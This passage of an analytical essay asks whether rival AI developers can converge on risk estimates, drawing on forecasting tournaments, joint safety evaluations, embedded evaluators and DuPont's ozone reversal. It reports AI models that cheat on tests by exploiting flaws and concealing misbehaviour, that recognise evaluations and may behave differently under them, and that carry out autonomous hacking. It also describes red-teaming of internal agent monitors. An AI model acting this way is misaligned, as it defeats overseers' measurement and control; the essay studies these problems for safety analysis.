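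Some pairs would converge more. A sceptic, alias Flint, put the chance of the METR finding at 1%, while Riley, a concerned participant, put it at 55%. Learning whether METR found the capabilities should remove 23% of their disagreement on the researchers' measure. Other pairs would get no closer or move further apart. Some concerned participants said a positive finding would reassure them, because it would mean evaluators were catching dangers in time. One sceptic objected that a model might only just meet the criteria, and that a positive result would lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

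The wording of the question may also matter. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project thought one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the rest, because meeting it for a model built to run on specialised hardware would take a team of engineers. If so, METR could report that models were dangerous in most respects and the question would still resolve as "no", which would reassure people like Yael for a poor reason.

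The question about alignment researchers would have increased disagreement the most. For the median pair, the expected gap would rise by about a tenth on the study's measure, because the sceptic would ignore the result and the concerned participant would not. Participants also disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median probability was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But such growth would have made ten participants more worried and eight less worried, and four would not have changed their estimates. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign of more dangerous systems to come.

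### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the disagreement came from poor understanding, different short-term expectations, different long-term expectations, or a broader difference in how the two groups think about the world.

Misunderstanding probably explains little of the disagreement. In a survey at the end of the project, members of each group could describe the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as that side did. Sceptics thought that killing everyone is hard, that many separate things would have to go wrong, and that the case for AI risk was theoretical. Concerned participants thought that alignment was an unsolved technical problem, that AI was improving quickly, and that competition would make developers careless. Satisfaction with the other group was also fairly high, with seven sceptics and six concerned participants satisfied.

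The two groups failed to understand each other on at least one point. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out its opening claim, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics may have assumed that survival was the default and the concerned group that catastrophe was, so each side expected the other to explain how a long series of events could lead to a different outcome.

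Short-term expectations also explain little of the disagreement, since any single question about events up to 2030 accounted for only about 5–10% of it. But the researchers admit that they may have missed better questions. They also point out that someone who estimates the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to change their mind by much, because they can give at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever exceed 1%.

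Long-term expectations explain more of the disagreement. The researchers asked how likely AI was to cause a wider set of bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

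(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians of separate answers do not have to add up.)

The two groups almost agree over a thousand years, partly because the period is longer and partly because the forecasts cover a wider set of outcomes. Before 2100, the concerned group's odds of existential catastrophe were more than 200 times the sceptics', but its odds of some outcome from the wider set were only about 6.5 times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio to about 1.6. In percentage points, however, widening the set of outcomes increased the gap, and only extending the period reduced it.

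Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics said it would never happen. The sceptics expected that only humans would still be able to do some important tasks, and that robots would develop more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but choose not to deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

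Agreement about risk over the next thousand years would not produce a pause now, because a developer who expects the danger to arise after 2200 can put the risk at 30% and still see plenty of time to deal with it. Several sceptics thought their own low estimates were alarming, which is a more useful finding for a pause. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. A developer with that attitude might agree to a pause without first becoming more pessimistic.

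The researchers' last explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of other large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted for predicting the future. This difference in worldview is close to a difference in priors, though it also affects what each side counts as evidence.

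Readers disagreed about the worldview explanation. One commenter said the researchers had no grounds for calling the difference general until they knew whether the concerned group reasoned the same way about other subjects. Another thought that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, even if they don't usually do so. A third wrote that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record is probably not strong enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future.

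### When the forecasts came due

The superforecasters' record on AI has since proved weaker than that commenter assumed. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. AI had improved faster than either group expected, and the superforecasters' forecasts were further off than the experts'. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

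| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. An observer who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should therefore have moved to odds of 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would give about 65 to 1, but this would be a mistake because all four reflect the same trend, the rapid improvement of language models.

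A conclusion about danger is harder to draw. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts seem to have expected rapid technological change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

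Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports the earlier argument that developers could reduce their errors by pooling their estimates.

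Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Neither optimistic nor worried developers can therefore use these scores to show that the other side forecasts badly. The test was also weak, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

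Most of the cruxes from 2023 also cannot be settled until 2030, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face bears on one of them. The question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after the system showed power-seeking behaviour. The researchers' list of such behaviour includes autonomous hacking by an AI, so OpenAI's agents appear to meet that condition. It is less clear whether OpenAI's response counts as disabling the system. Even if it does, the median sceptic of 2023 would have raised their risk estimate only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

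### How well the forecasters stand in for executives

Each group had eleven people, so its median was one person's answer, and one person changing their mind could shift it. The institute also recruited people with extreme views and left out those in the middle, so the gap between the groups is wider than the gap between typical experts and typical superforecasters. The sceptics did more than twice as much work as the concerned group, but it was the concerned group whose estimates moved.

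No executive took part, and participants could change their minds more easily than an executive could. The institute paid them by the hour whatever they concluded, and its report uses aliases, so nobody had to defend a change of mind to investors or the press. A commenter on the institute's summary suspected the concerned side of bias, since people who work on AI safety would be among the most important in history if they were right, but thought superforecasters had little to lose by admitting a mistake. If people with so little at stake barely changed their views in eight weeks, argument alone is unlikely to do more to change the views of rival chief executives, who have a great deal to lose.

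But the participants mostly had only arguments to share. Neither side could run a secret test and show the other an alarming result, as two developers could. The table of cruxes records how people predicted they would react to such a result, and those predictions may have been wrong. A sceptic who writes down 1.3% for a world in which AI has twice killed large numbers of people might give a very different estimate after the first incident.

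## Tests and reports that rival developers produced together

Developers can test each other's models and publish the results, so they can share more than the forecasters' arguments. These results should be harder to dismiss than an opponent's essay, because a rival can examine how the testers obtained them.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and they published parallel reports that August. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their products so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

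Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's half of the exercise. They tested two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before they answer. They ran the same tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. One version of Claude simulated the users and invented the situations, and another graded the conversations, usually without being told which model had produced them. OpenAI (2025) ran its own tests on the two Claude models and compared them with the same four OpenAI models.

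| What the testers looked for | Tester | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping users do harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated, o3 rarely | Sonnet 4 about as cautious as o3, Opus 4 less so |
| Flattering users or endorsing their delusions | Anthropic | a problem in all but o3 | a problem in both |
| Secretly sabotaging a task | Anthropic | lower success rates | higher success rates, mostly because the set-up suited Claude |
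| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | OpenAI | o3 close behind Claude | slightly better than o3 |
| Resisting prompts designed to defeat safety training | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini stronger | weaker |
| Inventing facts | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini answered more often and invented more | declined to answer up to 70% of the time |
| Scheming against the developer or user | OpenAI | o3 among the best, o4-mini weak | Sonnet 4 among the best, Opus 4 weak when reasoning |

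OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on many points. Both rated o3 highly, and Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models. Anthropic's praise for a competitor's models deserves particular weight because it runs against its commercial interest.

Neither company stated a risk estimate. Both wrote that they were studying what models might try to do, not how likely real harm was. Anthropic's researchers described their concern in words that a reader cannot convert into a probability. They found no model "egregiously misaligned" and were not acutely worried about sabotage or loss of control, but they were somewhat worried about misuse and flattery with every model except o3.

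Anthropic's tests probably wouldn't have changed OpenAI's risk estimate much. OpenAI wrote that the tests reinforced its internal findings about reasoning models and mostly exposed weaknesses it was already working on. A finding that a developer would expect whether or not the danger is real has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Each side could also discount unwelcome results because of how the tests were designed. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. Some of OpenAI's prompts came from people who had been looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so those prompts could easily miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Even Anthropic's own tools gave conflicting results for o3. It did better than the Claude models in many of the main tests, but no better when a second automated auditor investigated each model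 50 times without a prepared list of scenarios.

Bowman and colleagues expect joint exercises to remain a small part of their testing because organising them takes so much work. They think publishing the test materials would spread the benefits more widely, since any developer or outside evaluator could then run the same test.

### One measurement, three answers

A single tester can also get several results from the same data. In June 2026 METR, the evaluation organisation named in the forecasters' best crux, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

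METR found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. On some tasks, Sol exploited flaws in the test or found hidden information about the answers instead of solving the task as METR intended. METR (2026) gave a different estimate for each way of scoring these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
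| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whereas the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The middle estimate has such a wide interval because discarding the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

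The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone deciding whether to hire Sol as a programmer should count cheating as failure. Someone who fears that AI systems will get around human controls may see a successful exploit as a sign that they can. Two developers could therefore report 11 hours and 270 hours from the same trials, each with a defensible reason.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, but METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

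METR's reading of the cheating shows how much an interpretation can depend on assumptions. Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI had noticed incidents and reported them. This reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a future model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A developer that assumes its monitoring works would take the same result as good news. METR adds that testing a model shortly before release cannot settle which interpretation is right, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

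### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Lists of tasks like METR's wear out as models improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a measure that does not depend on any such list in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that developers kept out of its training, and a lower figure is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which for a text of N tokens is

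log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to Pachocki, a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further surprising abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at 0.76, and would reach about 50% at 0.70. No one could have predicted from these modest improvements which abilities would appear at each level.

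Pachocki lists comparison between companies as the first difficulty with perplexity, since developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. OpenAI's published figures come from predicting its own internal code, which rivals cannot use to test their models. He hopes developers will find transferable ways to compare models if they agree to be open with one another. He also concedes that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. The measure also misses improvements made after pretraining, he acknowledges, such as teaching a model to reason step by step.

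The last weakness is visible in OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a far less capable system released almost three years earlier. He also relays a concern that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, an explanation Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

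Ivanov estimates how much progress perplexity misses in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies' private models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure the result applies to those models, particularly if a cap pushed developers to put all their effort into other methods.

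Comparable scores would still have some value, because they would at least show how quickly each rival's models were improving. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether rivals work to comparable standards. But perplexity measures capability, not danger, so two developers could accept every score and keep their risk estimates of 20% and 0.1%.

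### Why passing a test may prove little

Safety tests are meant to provide the evidence about danger that capability scores leave out. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. A pass is then 4.75 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well during it, so that they pass 85% of the time, a pass is only about 1.12 times as likely from a safe model.

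The table applies both versions of the test to a worried developer with a prior of 20% and an optimistic one with a prior of 0.1%.

| | Dangerous models don't recognise the test | Dangerous models recognise the test |
|---|---|---|
| Worried developer after a pass | 5.0% | 18.3% |
| Optimistic developer after a pass | 0.02% | 0.09% |
| Worried developer after a failure | 80% | 43% |
| Optimistic developer after a failure | 1.6% | 0.3% |

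A pass on the sound version of the test lowers the worried developer's risk estimate to 5%, the illustrative threshold for a pause. A pass on the compromised version barely changes the estimate. About fourteen independent passes on the compromised version would lower it as much as one pass on the sound version, but independent passes would be hard to get because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones.

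Test recognition also makes failures weaker evidence of danger. A dangerous model that doesn't recognise the test fails it 80% of the time, compared with 5% for a safe model, so the likelihood ratio is 16. If dangerous models usually recognise the test, the ratio is only 3. Optimists then have less reason to worry after a failure, just as pessimists have less reason to relax after a pass.

Developers may also disagree about whether models recognize that they are being tested. For example, two developers might both think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, then watch it pass a test. If only one of them thinks dangerous models can spot the test, that developer's estimate falls to 18.3%, while the other's falls to 5.0%.

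The pass rates above are invented, but researchers have measured models' ability to recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

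A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, so the 0.83 cannot be converted directly into a pass rate. But METR saw Sol reason a good deal about its test environment in 2026. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the organisation's work with OpenAI showed that awareness of testing affects behaviour. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as perplexity falls, and current methods of checking alignment to get worse.

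### Joint assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reached a similar view of testing. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations backed it. The writers agreed that AI had continued to improve quickly, especially in mathematics, coding and working without supervision, and that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

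The report left open the questions on which the developers' estimates differ most, including whether progress would slow, continue or speed up by 2030. It described expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI as divided. Shared evidence had produced agreement about what current models do, but not about how likely a catastrophe is. The report also does not bind any company, because independent experts wrote it.

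Researchers from rival companies and universities co-authored a paper on automated AI research in September 2026. A joint paper shows which statements people at competing companies can all accept in public. It shows less about how much they disagree, because co-authors can usually finish a paper by calling a disputed question uncertain.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could make test results more informative if they also saw how a company trained and monitored the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing them inside the companies. Problems like those behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught them. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release. The danger also depends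 on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops, ABC News reported. He committed Anthropic to doing so, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving outside evaluators access to its internal systems, starting with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received hardware, office space and system access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and model design details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the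 company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions.

OpenAI's version, which it announced on 16 November, is narrower. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, four organisations will each examine a different part of its work:

- Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
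- Goodfire will analyse models during training.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward).
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Apollo Research has six people there for four months. It secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least judge how much to trust a reassuring conclusion.

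Several researchers think the programme falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but agrees that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

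Giving evaluators better access could restore some of the value that tests lose when models recognise them. Suppose evaluators who can inspect a model's training and its behaviour inside the company cut the pass rate of dangerous models from 85% to 40%, while safe models still pass 95% of the time. Safe models would then be about 2.4 times as likely to pass as dangerous ones, up from 1.12 times. If evaluators were free to publish, it would also be harder for a company to hide an alarming result from rivals and investors.

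METR's work inside both companies may matter more for convergence than either arrangement alone, because an evaluator who has seen inside two rivals can judge them by one standard, which neither rival can do itself. In the 2025 exercise, each company chose its own tests, which made the two sets of results hard to compare. In 2026, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both attempts found new vulnerabilities.

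However, the rivals will mostly learn METR's conclusions and not the confidential evidence behind them, so they will have to trust its judgement. The most optimistic developer may not trust METR, just as most of the sceptical forecasters expected to ignore it if alignment researchers changed their minds. But that developer would have less excuse for ignoring a warning from evaluators it had chosen and let inside the company.

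## How DuPont came to accept the evidence on ozone, 1974 to 1988

In March 1988 the American chemical company DuPont promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and plastic foam. Nine days earlier, a panel of scientists that included a DuPont employee had reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over much of the northern hemisphere. DuPont was the world's largest producer of CFCs and had defended them for fourteen years. Like an optimistic AI developer, it had led its industry while insisting the alarm was premature.

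### The hypothesis and the pledge

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, worked out what would happen to them. They argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

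Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Losing ozone endangers people because ozone blocks the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer.

A DuPont vice president, Raymond McCarthy, dismissed the idea before Congress that year as speculation, according to Multinational Monitor (1990). But DuPont also promised, in testimony and newspaper advertisements, to stop production "should reputable evidence show" that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone, according to Smith's (1998) study of the company's ethics. One advertisement ran in The New York Times on 30 June 1975. About two weeks later, according to the Greenpeace report *Du Pont*, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale".

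The pledge resembled an AI developer's advance statement of what evidence would change its mind. But it did not specify how much ozone had to disappear, how to measure the loss or who would judge the evidence. DuPont could therefore repeat the pledge for years while maintaining that the evidence was still lacking.

Consumers acted on much weaker evidence. Shoppers could easily switch to another kind of container, so even a small chance of harm was reason enough to do so, and many Americans stopped buying aerosols. In 1978 the government banned CFCs in most aerosols. Smith estimates that DuPont lost a third of its CFC business.

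### Why DuPont's doubts were reasonable

For several years the research mostly favoured DuPont. A National Academy of Sciences report had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16%. A New Jersey Institute of Technology chronology records that the academy had cut its estimate to 5–9% by March 1982. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, says the estimate soon fell to 2–4%.

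Measurements did not show a loss of ozone either. In 1981 an industry paper for the United Nations Environment Programme compared three analyses of ground-station records for 1970 to 1979. The University of Wisconsin found a change in ozone of +0.8%, Princeton +1.7% and DuPont +1.0%, each with a margin of error wider than the change itself. DuPont was therefore right to say in 1979 that nobody had ever detected ozone depletion. An honest Bayesian in its position would have become less worried in these years, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

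But the three groups had all analysed the same measurements, so a flaw in the usual way of averaging them could have misled all three.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. No model had predicted a loss so large or rapid, and researchers argued about whether chlorine or natural processes had caused it.

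DuPont reviewed its position in June 1986. Two of its scientists, Joseph Steed and Mack McFarland, used standard atmospheric models and found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

In a statement that September, DuPont called for worldwide limits but maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, noting that twenty years of measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone. But it now saw more risk in waiting. In the 1970s it had reasoned that ozone loss would be slow and that research would soon settle the question. By 1986 it thought the answers could take decades, and CFC production was growing again. Amodei's view of a pause changed similarly when he revised his estimate of what developers could do with extra time.

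Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to a Clinton White House summary, the protocol required them to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels by 1989 and halve it by 1998. Hoffman and Wells note in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons* that the negotiators did not take into account early signs that ozone had already declined worldwide.

On 16 September, the day of the signing, a research aircraft flew from Chile into the ozone hole. C&EN (1988) reported that chlorine monoxide (ClO in the equations above) rose to about 500 times its normal level as ozone fell sharply. This was strong evidence that chlorine caused the hole. But the chemistry over Antarctica was unusual, so a sceptic could accept the finding and still doubt that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer over populated countries.

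On 22 February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to honour its pledge. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. The Ozone Trends Panel published its findings on 15 March. On 24 March Heckert wrote to the senators again, citing "important new information", and announced that DuPont would phase out CFCs completely.

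### What the Ozone Trends Panel had

In June 1987 a NASA scientist named Heath reported satellite measurements showing a 4% loss of ozone over seven years. The panel set out to check this finding and estimated that the northern hemisphere had lost only 1.7–3% since 1969, with losses of up to 6% in winter. DuPont did not change its position when Heath reported his figure, and did so only after the panel gave its smaller estimate.

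The panel had broader backing than any single study because NASA, other American agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP sponsored it jointly. Rowland, whose hypothesis DuPont had disputed since 1974, led its chapter on ozone trends. McFarland also worked on the chapter and was the only panel member from industry. McFarland (2007) testified that he had studied ozone for the US government before joining DuPont in 1983.

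The panel also re-examined the original measurements. *Neil Harris* (Brysse, 2009) is an interview with the chemist who did much of this work as Rowland's doctoral student. Earlier analyses had averaged the whole year and given little weight to the winter months because winter readings vary more. These averages hid the largest losses, which were in winter and at high latitudes.

Harris first compared each month's average ozone level before 1970 with its average afterward, using the record from Arosa in Switzerland, which dates back to 1926. Ozone had clearly fallen in winter, and stations in North America showed a similar pattern. He thinks earlier researchers would probably have found the trend if they had looked at the seasons separately.

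Others on the panel checked whether the instruments were reliable. One member had been removing bad data from the station records. Another had maintained the reference instrument for the ground network since the early 1960s, and spent about an hour explaining his method while his colleagues tried and failed to find a mistake. His results worried the NASA team, which re-examined its satellite and found that one component had degraded. Harris remembers McFarland as one of the people whose questions moved the discussion forward.

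An example with invented numbers shows why this checking mattered. Suppose a sceptical company thinks there is a 5% chance that ozone is falling worldwide. It thinks a satellite team would report a decline 90% of the time if the decline were real and 30% of the time if it were not, because instruments drift. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a reported decline raises the company's estimate from 5% to 13.6%. If the company's own expert has helped test the data, it may put the chance of a false finding at only 1%. The likelihood ratio is then 90, and the same report raises the estimate from 5% to 82.6%.

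In *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, Parson (2003) reaches a similar conclusion about the whole history of the treaty. He argues that authoritative assessments changed what companies and governments did, when scientific claims alone had not, however well verified. In the chapter *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, he traces the spread of calls for a complete phase-out to the resolution of two 1985 claims, one of extreme seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica and the other of large losses worldwide.

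### Other explanations for the reversal

DuPont attributed its decision to the evidence. Dwight Bedsole, one of its managers, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. But DuPont had an obvious interest in saying so, and Maxwell and Briscoe think that commercial and political reasons had largely settled the matter by 1986.

DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and in 1988 it hoped to have those for refrigeration within five years. They would cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, but customers could absorb this because CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Higher prices and fewer competitors could make a poor business a good one if regulation forced customers to switch. Technical progress alone cannot explain DuPont's change of position, because the company had identified several alternatives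 by 1980 and then stopped developing them. Smith found that DuPont's research spending on substitutes reached the company's normal level only in 1988, after the treaty had assured a market.

DuPont also had little money at stake. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, or 2% of its sales. In the early 1980s, its after-tax operating income from CFCs was about 3% of CFC revenue. If that margin still held in 1988, DuPont was giving up roughly $18 million a year, so it needed less convincing than a company whose whole business was at stake. But CFCs had been a small part of DuPont's business for years, so their size doesn't explain why it reversed its position that month.

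The effect of expected regulation is harder to separate from that of the evidence. Steed had believed since 1986 that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont much preferred international rules, because American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market through the 1978 aerosol ban while European companies continued to sell CFCs for sprays. In 1988 its officials realised that the panel's findings would soon bring stricter limits. The report could therefore have changed DuPont's position by convincing the company both that CFCs were dangerous and that a ban was coming.

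Rivals also affected the timing of DuPont's withdrawal. DuPont's vice president for external affairs argued that other producers would announce first if the company waited, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit. By August two other American producers, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, had said they would also leave the business, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

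When DuPont first supported limits in 1986, European producers suspected that it had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and they would accept only limits that allowed some growth. An executive at the British producer ICI said DuPont's 1988 announcement was not a major shift, because it was already clear that these CFCs would eventually disappear. DuPont's rivals were thus slow to treat its change of position as evidence about the ozone layer, since it might profit from the change. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how ICI also went from opposing binding international rules to supporting them.

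The commercial explanations account well for why DuPont supported limits in 1986 and why it could give up CFCs so cheaply in 1988. The panel's report best explains why DuPont announced a phase-out on 24 March after refusing one on 4 March. If the company had already decided to leave the business and wanted public credit for it, it would have had little reason to send three senators an embarrassing refusal.

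Even after DuPont accepted the hazard, it disagreed with others about how fast to act. In January 1990 it testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign group. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported that in October 1991, after new United Nations findings that ozone loss was accelerating, DuPont moved up its own CFC phase-out deadline to 1996.

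### Which conditions AI risk shares

Scientists could measure the ozone loss in dispute. Stations had recorded total ozone, a single quantity, with similar instruments for decades. Even so, the loss did not show in the usual averages, and it took a joint reanalysis by the panel to reveal it. AI risk has no comparable measure. METR's three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely, even though they came from one set of trials and concerned only capability. AI developers could copy the panel's method more easily than its measurement. Researchers from rival companies could examine the same raw records together and look for mistakes in one another's tests.

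The damage was also visible before the worst of it had happened, since a 3% loss of ozone was a smaller amount of the loss people feared. AI has caused incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, but human extinction would be a different kind of harm from a security breach. Nobody knows how capable AI would have to be for the danger to become catastrophic, and uncertainty about such thresholds has undermined cooperation in experiments.

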